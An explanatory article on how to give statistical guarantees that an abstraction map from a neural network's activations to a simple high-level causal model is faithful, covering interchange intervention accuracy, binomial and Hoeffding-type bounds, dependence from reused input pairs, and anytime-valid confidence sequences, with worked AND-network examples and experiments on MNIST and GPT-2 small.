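# Statistical guarantees that an abstraction map extracted from a neural network is faithful

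## What does a certificate of fidelity claim about an abstraction map?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the network can inspect its activations, but a large network has very many of them, and they are unlabeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network as an instance of a simpler procedure that a person can read. An explanation of this kind consists of a small model with a few named variables, such as "the first two objects are equal", and an abstraction map, which is a function from the network's activations to the values of those variables.

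Most such maps are only approximately right. Researchers test them by changing the network's activations during a run, making the matching change in the small model, and comparing the results. They usually report the share of matches as a single score. A certificate of fidelity adds a guarantee that, with confidence 1−δ, the network and the small model disagree on at most a fraction ε of such tests. Asiaee (2026) put the common interpretability tests into this form in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

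### The network as a causal model

These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple causal model is a correct simplification of a detailed one. The theory treats the network as a causal model, meaning a set of variables each computed from others by a fixed function. In Asiaee's running example, an input X determines a first layer of activations, H₁ = f₁(X), which determines a second layer, H₂ = f₂(H₁), which determines the output, Y = f₃(H₂). The same input with the same change to the activations always gives the same output, so the only randomness comes from choosing which inputs and changes to try.

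An intervention overwrites one or more variables during a run, and the later layers then compute from the new values. The small model, known in the literature as the high-level model, has the same form, and its few variables can be overwritten in the same way.

Two maps connect the models. The state map τ is the abstraction map proper, and takes a full set of activations to values of the high-level variables. The intervention map ω takes an intervention on the high-level model to the corresponding one inside the network. The high-level model is an exact abstraction if, for every input x and every high-level intervention i in the agreed set,

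τ(state of the network on x under ω(i)) = state of the high-level model on x under i.

Intervening in the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding intervention directly in the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the standard statement of the theory for neural networks, defines ω in the other direction, from network to high-level model, but its condition means the same thing. The two maps can't be chosen independently, because under the definitions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), τ determines which interventions correspond.

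Researchers almost always use interchange interventions, which need two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activations that the map assigns to some high-level variable, then runs the network on the base with those activations replaced by the recorded ones. The experimenter also runs the high-level model on the base, with the variable set to the value it has on the source. If the outputs of the network and the high-level model match, the map passes that test.

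The method inserts only values from real runs, so nobody has to invent an activation vector that means "equal". But this also narrows the claim. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the resulting relation interchange abstraction and classes it as weaker than one that holds for arbitrary inserted values. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the same restricted notion and argue that perfect agreement under it is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

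Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the two models give the same output. The criterion for "the same output" depends on the task. For a language model, *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts the outputs as the same when the language model's highest-scoring token after the intervention is the one the high-level model gives.

### A case small enough to enumerate

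Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who proposed IIA, illustrate it with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, and answers True if both are True. The network has two hidden units. With True coded as 1 and False as 0, they compute

H₁ = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂ and H₂ = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂,

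and the network answers True if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1. The proposed map pairs V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The network is correct on all four inputs. To test the map for V₁, we take H₁ from the source and keep H₂ from the base. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. In 12 of them, both the high-level model and the network output False. In the other four, the source has a True first input and the base has a True second input, so the high-level output is True. The network's sums in these four cases are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95. Only the first exceeds the threshold, so three of the 16 swaps fail. Swapping H₂ instead produces the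 same four sums and three more failures. The network and the high-level model agree on 26 of the 32 interventions, so the IIA is 81.25%.

The failures arise because each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input, and the threshold is so high that the network relies on this extra contribution to reach it. On ordinary inputs, the extra contributions always lead to the right answer. A swap can combine an H₁ of 0.45 with an H₂ of 0.50, a pair that no input produces, and their sum is below the threshold. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a failed swap. Afterward, all 32 interventions agreed and the answers to the four ordinary inputs were unchanged, so a test of ordinary accuracy could not have distinguished the network before training from the network after it.

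None of this requires statistics, because trying all 32 interventions gives the exact disagreement rate, 6/32 or 18.75%. The rate still depends on which tests are included. Four of the 16 pairs use the same input as base and source, so the swap changes nothing, and excluding them would lower the network's IIA from 81.25% to 75%.

### How researchers find a map

A low score can also mean that the network does contain the variable but the map looks for it in the wrong place. A second AND network shows how, this one from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Its hidden layer is simply the input turned through 20 degrees:

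h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ and h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂,

with the answer True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (False, True) as base and (True, True) as source, and swap V₁. The high-level answer is True. If V₁ is paired with h₁, the network's sum after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it answers False. Now turn the hidden layer back through 20 degrees before the swap. The two coordinates are then exactly the two inputs, the swap changes (0, 1) into (1, 1), and turning the result forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is True. In the rotated coordinates every swap succeeds.

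Distributed alignment search, the method which that paper introduced, finds such a rotation by training. It assumes that a high-level variable occupies k directions in a layer of activations, and these need not line up with individual neurons. If the columns of a matrix W are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the swap replaces the base activations h(b) by

h(b) + W·Wᵀ·(h(s) − h(b)),

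where h(s) are the source activations. This imports the source's values along the chosen directions and leaves everything else alone. For each pair of inputs the procedure performs the swap, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how far the output lies from the one that the high-level model gives after the matching swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to reduce that distance. The network and the high-level model both stay frozen, and only the map changes.

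The gain over earlier methods was large. In the 2023 paper's hierarchical equality task, the network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For a high-level model that computes both equalities, the learned map reached an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. These scores come from the data used to train the map, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. The method is still widely used, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to Llama, a family of large language models, to locate the variables of an addition procedure.

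### From a score to a certificate

Enumeration is feasible for problems somewhat larger than the AND network. For a version of hierarchical equality with only three possible objects, Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper counts 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps from a single source and 531,441 swaps from two sources, and their code checks a hand-built network on all of them. Enumeration is infeasible for networks of practical interest. In one of Asiaee's experiments, on a network that classifies handwritten digits, a test consists of two images and a list of which of up to 256 coordinates to swap. For one pair of images there are 2²⁵⁶ such lists, about 10⁷⁷, so the experimenter has to run a sample of the tests and infer the results of the rest.

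An inference needs a definite target. Let D be the distribution from which test inputs come, and Π the rule for drawing interventions. Draw an input X from D and an intervention I from Π, and carry out the matched interventions. Let Z be 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they agree. The disagreement rate is

R = P(Z = 1), with (X, I) drawn from D × Π,

and the IIA over the whole population of tests is 1 − R. A different D or Π gives a different R. Published scores often have a humbler meaning. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, defines IIA as the proportion of agreeing pairs in a given dataset, which is a fact about those pairs and at best an estimate of 1 − R for anything wider.

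A certificate is the statement R ≤ ε, issued by a procedure that looks at a random sample of tests and satisfies

P(the procedure issues the statement although R > ε) ≤ δ.

The tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are easy to confuse, particularly when both are 0.05. The tolerance concerns future interventions. If the certificate is true, a new test drawn from D × Π will show a disagreement with probability at most ε. The failure probability concerns the sample already drawn, and it limits the chance that the sample contains so few of the map's failures that a false certificate is issued. Suppose a thousand laboratories test the same map, each with a fresh sample, at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If R is actually 0.08, the certificate is false, and on average no more than ten laboratories will issue it. If R is 0.02, every certificate they issue is correct.

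For a fixed map and fixed distributions, R is a fixed number, and "95% confidence" does not mean that the map is right with probability 95% or that it is right about 95% of the network. More testing can make δ as small as one likes. It can also bring the certified ε down towards R, but never below it, because R is a property of the map and only a better map has a lower R. The next section calculates how many tests a given ε and δ require.

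Because R is an average, a certificate doesn't show which interventions produce the disagreements. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, and found a place in its seventh layer that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true, and IIA was high for swaps within a group and low for swaps between groups. When "A and B" is false, the answer equals C, so a feature that tracks only C can be mistaken for the answer. A certificate that R ≤ 0.25 could be sound here and still mislead a user who mostly cares about swaps between groups. Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention a definition that uses the largest disagreement over all interventions instead of the average, but random sampling alone cannot bound that maximum, because a single untested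 intervention may exceed any proposed bound.

### What the number is for

The authors of IIA held that a higher score gives more licence to reason about the high-level model in place of the network. For someone who wants to verify a network, that is too vague to use. Suppose an engineer has a requirement φ on outputs, for instance that a controller never gives two contradictory commands. Proving φ for a network with billions of parameters may be hopeless, while for a high-level model with a dozen variables a computer can check every case. The proof carries over to the network only as far as the two agree. In any test where the network's output violates φ, either the high-level output violates it too or the two outputs differ, and so

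P(network violates φ) ≤ P(high-level model violates φ) + R.

If the check has shown that the high-level model never violates φ, the network violates it in at most a share R of cases drawn from D × Π. A certificate at ε = 0.02 bounds that share at 2%, with confidence 1−δ. Without a bound on R, the proof establishes nothing about the network. Even a 2% bound is too weak to be useful if the requirement allows only one violation in a million.

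A requirement on normal behaviour can be checked without interventions, because it only concerns agreement between outputs. IIA reduces to this agreement when base and source are the same input, as Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. Interventions matter when the engineer wants to reason about the inside of the network, for example to predict what it would have done if some variable had been different.

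The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), compares only outputs, whereas the exact condition of causal abstraction compares whole states, including the values of the high-level variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also compares only outputs, on the grounds that most experiments have an output-level score available. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that such a score leaves out the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph.

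Agreement in the variable does not guarantee agreement in the output, or the reverse, and the first AND network illustrates both. H₁ is at least 0.45 whenever the first input is True and at most 0.05 whenever it is False, so a cut at 0.25 recovers V₁ from the activations without error on all four inputs. Yet 3 of the 16 swaps on V₁ give the wrong output. In 8 of the 16 swaps, the second input of the base is False, so both models answer False whatever value is swapped in, and these tests could not expose any mistake about V₁.

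Another difficulty is that an experiment with interchange interventions may never define a function from activations to values, because the experimenter needs to know which activations to swap but not what they mean. Chang and colleagues say explicitly that their method produces a way to intervene, not a map from neural states to abstract values. Geiger and colleagues (2025) stipulate that an activation pattern produced by some input receives the value that the high-level model computes for that input. This rule suffices for the theory, but it does not help an engineer who wants to read the variable off the activations on a new input, because finding the value requires running the high-level model.

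Such an engineer needs an explicit decoder for the variable and a bound on a second error rate, the probability that the decoded value differs from the one in the high-level model. Each test of the decoder also yields a 0 or a 1, so the same statistics apply. The engineer has to score the decoder separately because a low R does not imply that the decoder is accurate.

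## How many intervention tests does a certificate need?

The number of tests depends on the tolerance ε, the failure probability δ, how many disagreements turn up, and whether the tests are independent, but not on the size of the network or the number of possible interventions. Sampling from the 10⁷⁷ possible swaps in a digit classifier requires no more tests than sampling from a few thousand.

The calculation is simplest when the experimenter fixes the map before drawing any test data and fixes the number of tests, n, before seeing any result. Tests then fail independently, each with probability equal to the disagreement rate R. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about prediction rules: if nobody used the sample to choose the rule, its errors on the sample are independent, and each occurs with probability equal to the rule's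 true error rate. The experimenter has to infer R from the share of tests that fail, R̂ = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n. Checking the data repeatedly or choosing among many candidate maps requires wider bounds, which later sections derive.

### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that R̂ falls far below R. It holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it also covers graded measures of disagreement. To derive it, pick a positive number s and apply Markov's inequality to the exponential of the summed differences R − Zᵢ:

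P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[exp(s·Σ(R − Zᵢ))].

Because the tests are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n equal factors. A lemma, also due to Hoeffding, shows that each factor is at most e^(s²/8), whatever the distribution of the score. The right-hand side is then at most exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, and so

P(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

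R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The same argument limits the chance that R̂ lies far above R. A two-sided interval splits δ between its lower and upper ends, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). Asiaee turns this two-sided form into a planning rule of at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests for a half-width of ε. At 95% confidence, a half-width of 0.01 takes ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 tests, and halving the half-width takes four times as many.

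A certificate needs only an upper bound on the failure rate R, which reduces the number of tests to 14,979. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of 0.01 to the observed failure rate, so it certifies R ≤ 0.01 only if all 14,979 tests pass.

### Counting failures exactly

For 0–1 scores, this is about fifty times as many tests as necessary. If R is greater than 0.01, each test passes with probability below 0.99, so the chance that 299 independent tests all pass is below 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. An experimenter who certifies R ≤ 0.01 only if all 299 tests pass therefore issues a false certificate with probability below 5%.

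For other values, the number of failure-free tests must be at least ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1−ε)), or about ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. At 95% confidence, that is about 3/ε.

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples that contain failures. The number of failures in n independent tests follows a binomial distribution. If k tests fail, the upper bound on R is the value p that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j)·pʲ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

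where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. With any R above p, a result as good as k failures or fewer would have had a probability below δ. For k = 0 the equation reduces to (1−p)ⁿ = δ, the failure-free case.

Allowing some failures requires more tests but makes a good map more likely to pass. A map with R = 0.002 should be certified at ε = 0.01, yet it has only a 55% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the experimenter can instead plan for 473 tests with at most one failure, 628 with at most two, or 1,049 with at most five. The same map passes the last of these plans 98% of the time. The experimenter must choose the plan before testing. Someone who starts with 299 tests, sees one failure and continues to 473 has given the map a second chance to pass, so the 5% limit on the probability of certifying a bad map no longer holds.

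Higher confidence costs little, because δ enters only through its logarithm. With no failures and ε = 0.01, going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises the number of tests from 299 to 1,375. Smaller tolerances are expensive. Each tenfold reduction in ε takes ten times as many tests, and certifying R ≤ 10⁻⁶ takes 2,995,731 tests without a failure. At one second per test, that is about 35 days of computing. (Hoeffding's bound would ask for 1.5 trillion tests.)

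A better formula can't reduce the three million tests. If R is just above ε, a sample of n random tests has a probability of almost (1−ε)ⁿ of containing no failures. Any procedure that issues a certificate after a clean sample will be wrong with that probability, so it needs (1−ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the same condition as before. Using fewer tests requires either a way to find rare failures other than plain sampling or an assumption about where they are.

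### When the variance is small

Hoeffding's bound is loose for good maps because his lemma has to cover the worst case, a score with variance 1/4, such as a fair coin. A 0–1 score with R = 0.01 has variance R(1−R) = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities use the variance V of the score itself. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the version

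R ≤ R̂ + √(2V·ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

At V = 1/4, the square-root term equals Hoeffding's margin, so the last term makes the total margin wider than Hoeffding's. When V is close to zero, the square-root term nearly vanishes and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The difficulty is that the experimenter doesn't know V. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance V̂ of the sample:

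R ≤ R̂ + √(2V̂·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1)).

The larger constants allow for the risk that the sample variance is too low by chance. The table compares the upper bounds on R after 1,000 independent tests with 0–1 scores, at 95% confidence.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87% | 0.86% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 4.87% | 2.72% | 1.69% |
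| 100 | 13.87% | 13.44% | 11.70% |
| 500 | 53.87% | 55.16% | 52.6% |

For 0–1 scores, there is no reason to use any bound but the exact one. It is never looser than Hoeffding's, because it is computed from the true binomial probability, while Hoeffding's formula only gives an upper limit on that probability.

Graded scores, such as a distance between two output distributions, don't follow a binomial distribution, and there the choice is between Hoeffding and Bernstein. Bernstein is better when scores vary little and the sample is reasonably large. Hoeffding is better for small samples and for scores spread widely between 0 and 1. The difference can be large in practice. Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2 small's normal behavior returned when selected components got their original activations back, as a fraction between 0 and 1. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding interval extended about 0.070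 on either side of the estimate, and a variance-adaptive interval about 0.005. (Asiaee built both to allow repeated looks, so the first is wider than the formula above would give.)

### Why one fixed map is cheap to test

In learning theory, a guarantee of this form is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ and "approximately" to the tolerance ε. The guarantee holds for any input distribution D, and the experimenter needs to draw samples from D but doesn't need to know what it is.

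The reputation of PAC bounds for requiring enormous samples comes from a harder problem, in which a learner uses the sample to pick one rule from a class F. The rule that scores best on the sample may do so partly by luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the extreme case of a rule that assigns each new point the label of its nearest neighbor in the training data. This rule usually makes errors on new data, even though its training error is zero because each training point is its own nearest neighbor.

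The learner therefore needs a bound that holds for every rule in F at once. If F is finite, it is enough to allow each rule a failure probability of δ/|F|, and Hoeffding's margin becomes

√(ln(|F|/δ)/(2n)).

With a million candidate rules, a margin of 0.01 requires 84,057 tests, compared with 14,979 for a single rule. For an infinite class, such as all rotations of a layer of activations, a measure of the class's complexity must replace the number of rules, |F|, and the required number of tests can be much larger.

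A test of one fixed map is the case |F| = 1, so the extra term disappears. This holds whether a person guessed the map or gradient descent found it among infinitely many rotations, as long as the map is fixed before the experimenter draws a fresh test sample.

### Pairs that share inputs

All of these counts refer to independent tests, but interchange interventions easily lose independence when they reuse inputs. For example, 1,000 inputs yield 999,000 tests, because m inputs form m(m−1) ordered pairs of base and source. Geiger and colleagues' work on distributed alignment search formally defines IIA as an average over all such combinations, which makes the score over all recombined pairs look like the natural estimate.

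Each input appears in 1,998 of the 999,000 pairs, so the tests are not independent. If they were, the two-sided Hoeffding interval at 95% confidence would be ±0.14 percentage points. Suppose 1% of the inputs in D are troublesome, and a test fails whenever its base or its source is one of them. R is then 1.99%. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten troublesome inputs, give or take three, and each additional one adds about 0.2 points to the failure rate. The standard deviation of the score is therefore 0.62 points, about what 500 independent tests would give, whereas 999,000 independent tests would give 0.014 points.

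Statisticians call an average over all pairs, or all groups of some size, a U-statistic, and Hoeffding showed in 1963 how to bound one. Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, sets out the argument. Put the m inputs in some order and cut the list into ⌊m/2⌋ separate couples, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The couples share no inputs, so the tests on them are independent, and Hoeffding's bound applies to their average. Now repeat this for every possible order. Each ordered pair turns up equally often, so the average over all orders is exactly the average over all m(m−1) pairs. By Jensen's inequality, averaging cannot increase the expected exponential on which Hoeffding's proof rests. The bound therefore carries over with ⌊m/2⌋ in place of n:

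P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2⌊m/2⌋t²).

For 1,000 inputs the bound counts 500 tests, and the 95% interval is ±6.1 points. It is 45 times wider than the naive one.

Other designs follow the same logic:

- If each test uses a base and two sources, the bound counts ⌊m/3⌋ tests, or 333 for 1,000 inputs.
- If bases and sources come from separate pools, it counts only as many tests as the smaller pool has inputs. Pairing 1,000 bases with the same 50 sources gives 50,000 tests but an interval of ±19 points.
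- If the experimenter runs a random selection of B pairs instead of all of them, Pitcan's bound has two terms. One shrinks as B grows, and the other depends only on the number of inputs. Running more pairs from the same pool soon stops helping.

Researchers often draw their inputs without replacement from a finite dataset, which creates a further dependence. *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound still holds in this case and that rounding down is unnecessary, so 1,001 inputs count as 500.5 tests. The gain matters only when the sample has barely more inputs than a single test uses. The bound ignores how much of the dataset the sample covers. A researcher who has tested every pair in the dataset knows its IIA exactly, but the formula still returns a margin of error, which is meaningful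 only for a claim about inputs outside the dataset.

The U-statistic bound is safe but often wider than necessary. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a different pairwise score (half the squared difference between two random numbers), Pitcan found that the estimate stayed within 0.0046 of the truth in 95% of samples. Hoeffding's bound gave 0.0304 and Bernstein's gave 0.0140. A normal approximation based on how much each observation shifts the average also gave 0.0046, but it has no guarantee for finite samples. It also breaks down in the case that matters most for certificates, when no test fails, because the estimated variance and the error bar are then both zero.

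*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives a Bernstein bound for pairs. For a map with a true R of 2%, the bound would narrow the interval for 1,000 inputs from ±6.1 to ±2.0 percentage points, but it requires the variance.

For 0–1 scores, a simpler remedy is to divide the 1,000 inputs into 500 disjoint pairs before seeing any results and run one test on each pair. These tests are independent, so the exact binomial bound applies. If all 500 pass, R is at most 0.60% with 95% confidence. If all 999,000 pairs are tested and pass, Hoeffding's bound gives only R ≤ 5.5%. A researcher who has already tested all the pairs can still apply the binomial bound to 500 disjoint ones, provided the results did not influence which were chosen.

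### An error bar for a published IIA

Published IIA figures often come without error bars. The distributed alignment search paper reports training-data scores from the best of three runs. None of the formulas above applies to these scores, because the map and the choice of run both depended on that data.

Geiger and colleagues also built separate test sets, with 19,200 tests for the hierarchical equality task and either 1,920 or 1,000 for a language task, depending on the high-level model. If every test used fresh inputs, Hoeffding's two-sided 95% confidence intervals would be ±1.0, ±3.1 and ±4.3 percentage points, respectively. With a perfect score, the exact bound would be much tighter, certifying R ≤ 0.016% with 19,200 tests and R ≤ 0.30% with 1,000.

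Rounding can remove most of that advantage. An IIA printed as 1.00 could hide up to 95 failures in 19,200 tests, which would raise the upper bound from 0.016% (for zero failures) to 0.59%. Readers need the number of tests, failures and distinct inputs to compute a certificate, so papers should report all three.

Suppose a map fixed beforehand has a measured IIA of 95% over all 999,000 ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs. Treating the pairs as independent would put the true value between 94.9% and 95.1%, but Hoeffding's bound for U-statistics supports only an interval from 88.9% to 100%. If the test had instead used 500 disjoint pairs and found 25 failures, the exact 95% interval would run from 92.7% to 96.7%.

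## Does the guarantee survive early stopping and a directed search for failures?

The test counts so far are for a tester who fixes the number of tests in advance and looks at the results once. Researchers rarely work that way. They track failures as the tests run, stop when the map looks good enough, add a few hundred tests when it doesn't, and try more swaps like the ones that failed. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, keeps the certificate valid under these practices but requires more tests.

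### A fixed-size test under repeated checking

Suppose a map's disagreement rate R is just above 1%, so the statement R ≤ 0.01 is false. The exact binomial plans for certifying that statement at 95% confidence include 299 tests with no failures, 473 with at most one, and 1,049 with at most five. A tester who commits to any one of these plans wrongly certifies the map at most 5% of the time.

Another tester recomputes the bound after every test and stops as soon as it falls to 1%. The tester can first stop at test 299, where the map passes with probability 5.0%. If one test has failed by then, 174 more tests without a failure lead to a certificate at test 473. The probability of a false certificate by that point is 7.6%, and it rises to 9.3% by test 628 and 12.8% by test 1,049. It rises because each recomputation gives the map another chance to pass, and later failures cannot cancel a certificate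 already issued.

With unlimited testing, the probability approaches 100% as a map's R approaches 1% from above. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) gives the same limit for ordinary significance tests of a true null hypothesis.

Repeated testing can produce many false positives even in studies of ordinary length. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which no effect existed and ran a standard 5% test after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The test found an effect at some point in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. Even an honest tester can make this error. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that collecting more data because the first interval was inconclusive is enough to invalidate the next one.

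If the tester can plan the looks in advance, a simple correction is to divide δ among them. With six planned looks, each gets a sixth of 5%, and the first look then requires 477 clean tests instead of 299. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for verifying the optimizations that compilers apply to deep-learning models, offers either corrected binomial intervals at predetermined checkpoints or a confidence sequence, which needs no schedule.

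### Spending the error probability over time

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃, …, one after each test, such that

P(R lies in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1−δ.

An ordinary confidence interval Cₙ is guaranteed to contain R with probability 1−δ only if n is fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a stronger guarantee: with probability 1−δ, Cₙ contains R for every n simultaneously. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this is equivalent to validity under any stopping rule. A tester using a confidence sequence can therefore issue a certificate as soon as the upper end of the interval falls to ε.

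Asiaee's simplest construction applies Hoeffding's bound after every test and gives the nth look an error probability of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These probabilities add up to exactly δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the chance that at least one of the infinitely many intervals misses R is at most δ. The interval after n tests extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the observed failure rate.

The first few looks get most of the allowed error probability. With δ = 0.05, the first look gets 0.03 and the thousandth gets 3 × 10⁻⁸. The interval widens much less than δₙ shrinks, because its width depends on δₙ only through the logarithm. After 1,000 tests, the interval is ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±4.3 for a Hoeffding interval with the sample size fixed in advance.

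Some of this extra width is avoidable. The results after 1,000 and 1,001 tests are almost identical, yet the budget treats them as separate risks. Howard and colleagues derive a formula that exploits this overlap, and for scores between 0 and 1 it gives ±6.5 points after 1,000 tests. Their tightest sequences are at most twice as wide as a standard large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

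### Betting against a disagreement rate

Like the fixed-size version, these Hoeffding-type intervals are too wide for a map that rarely fails. Asiaee's second construction avoids this. It comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, and treats each candidate value m for the disagreement rate as a game of chance. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each test before seeing its result. After n tests the capital is

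Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)) · (1 + λ₂(Z₂ − m)) · … · (1 + λₙ(Zₙ − m)),

where Zₜ is the score of test t (1 for a disagreement, 0 for agreement) and λₜ is the bet. A negative λ pays off when tests are clean.

With m = 0.10 and a constant bet of λ = −1/2, a clean test multiplies the capital by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If R is exactly 0.10, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the game is fair. The capital shrinks on average if R is higher and tends to grow if R is lower.

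By Ville's inequality (1939), if a tester starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and the capital can't become negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A large capital is therefore evidence that the game isn't fair. For example, suppose the tester quits on first reaching 20. The average final capital can't exceed 1 in a fair game, but it would if more than one game in 20 reached 20. The bound holds for any number of rounds, so the tester can look at the capital after every test.

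The tester plays this game for all values of m at once, using the same test results. The confidence interval consists of the values of m whose capital is still below 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, this threshold is 20, so the tester can certify R ≤ 0.10 once the capital for every m above 0.10 has reached 20.

The interval is valid for any choice of bets, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results, but better bets make it narrower. Asiaee uses a rule called Online Newton Step, which starts at λ = 0 and, after each test, moves λ in the direction that would have increased the capital on that test. The steps become smaller as the results vary more, and λ stays between −1/2 and 1/2.

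The method only requires each score to have the same expected value given all the earlier scores, which is a weaker condition than independence. Tests that keep recombining a fixed pool of inputs violate it, because the early results reveal which inputs are likely to cause failures. The safe design is to draw a fresh pair of inputs for each test and never reuse an input.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* applies the same technique elsewhere in interpretability, to features that an auxiliary network extracts from GPT-2 small's activations. The test for each feature accumulates evidence about whether removing that feature changes the model's behavior. The method confirmed six of 89 candidate features.

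### Why a perfect map needs 64 tests instead of 29

One map in Asiaee's experiments makes no errors, because it compares a network with an unpruned copy of itself. The betting method takes 64 tests to certify R ≤ 0.10 for this map at 95% confidence. A fixed-size plan that tolerates no failures takes 29, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, which is below 0.05.

The freedom to stop early doesn't explain the gap. At m = 0.10, the betting rules allow bets as large as λ = −1/0.9, which stakes the whole capital on each test. Each clean test then multiplies the capital by 1/0.9, so it reaches 21.2 after 29 clean tests. A tester who always staked everything would certify the perfect map at test 29 and could still check the results as often as they liked. But the first failure would reduce the capital to zero, and no later evidence could restore it. Under the fixed-size plan, a single failure also prevents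 certification.

Asiaee's limit of 1/2 on the bet protects against that, but it also means a clean test adds at most 5% to the capital. The first three tests add very little because the bet starts at zero, and reaching 20 then takes another 61 tests at 5% each. In return, the tester keeps 55% of the capital after a failure and can still issue a certificate later. A failure also makes the rule bet temporarily in the opposite direction. Together, the lost capital and the reversed bets delay the certificate by roughly 30 tests. With one failure, the betting method therefore needs a little over 90 tests, compared with 46 for a fixed-size plan that tolerates one failure.

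Larger bets would narrow the gap. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping bets at one half or three quarters of the maximum stake. At a constant three quarters, a perfect map would need 38 tests, and a failure would reduce the capital to a quarter of its previous value. Asiaee's limit is more conservative than it looks when the tolerance is small, because each clean test earns only half as much as it would at the maximum stake. Certifying R ≤ 0.01 for a perfect map takes about 610 tests under this limit, compared with 299 for the fixed-size plan.

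### The experiments on digits and GPT-2 Small

The main experiment uses a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. It has two hidden layers of 512 units each and an accuracy above 98%. Asiaee built smaller versions of it by keeping 64, 128 or 256 units in the second hidden layer. Each smaller version serves as a high-level model whose variables are the units it keeps. These abstractions are compressed networks, so a certificate for one doesn't establish that a person could read it as an explanation.

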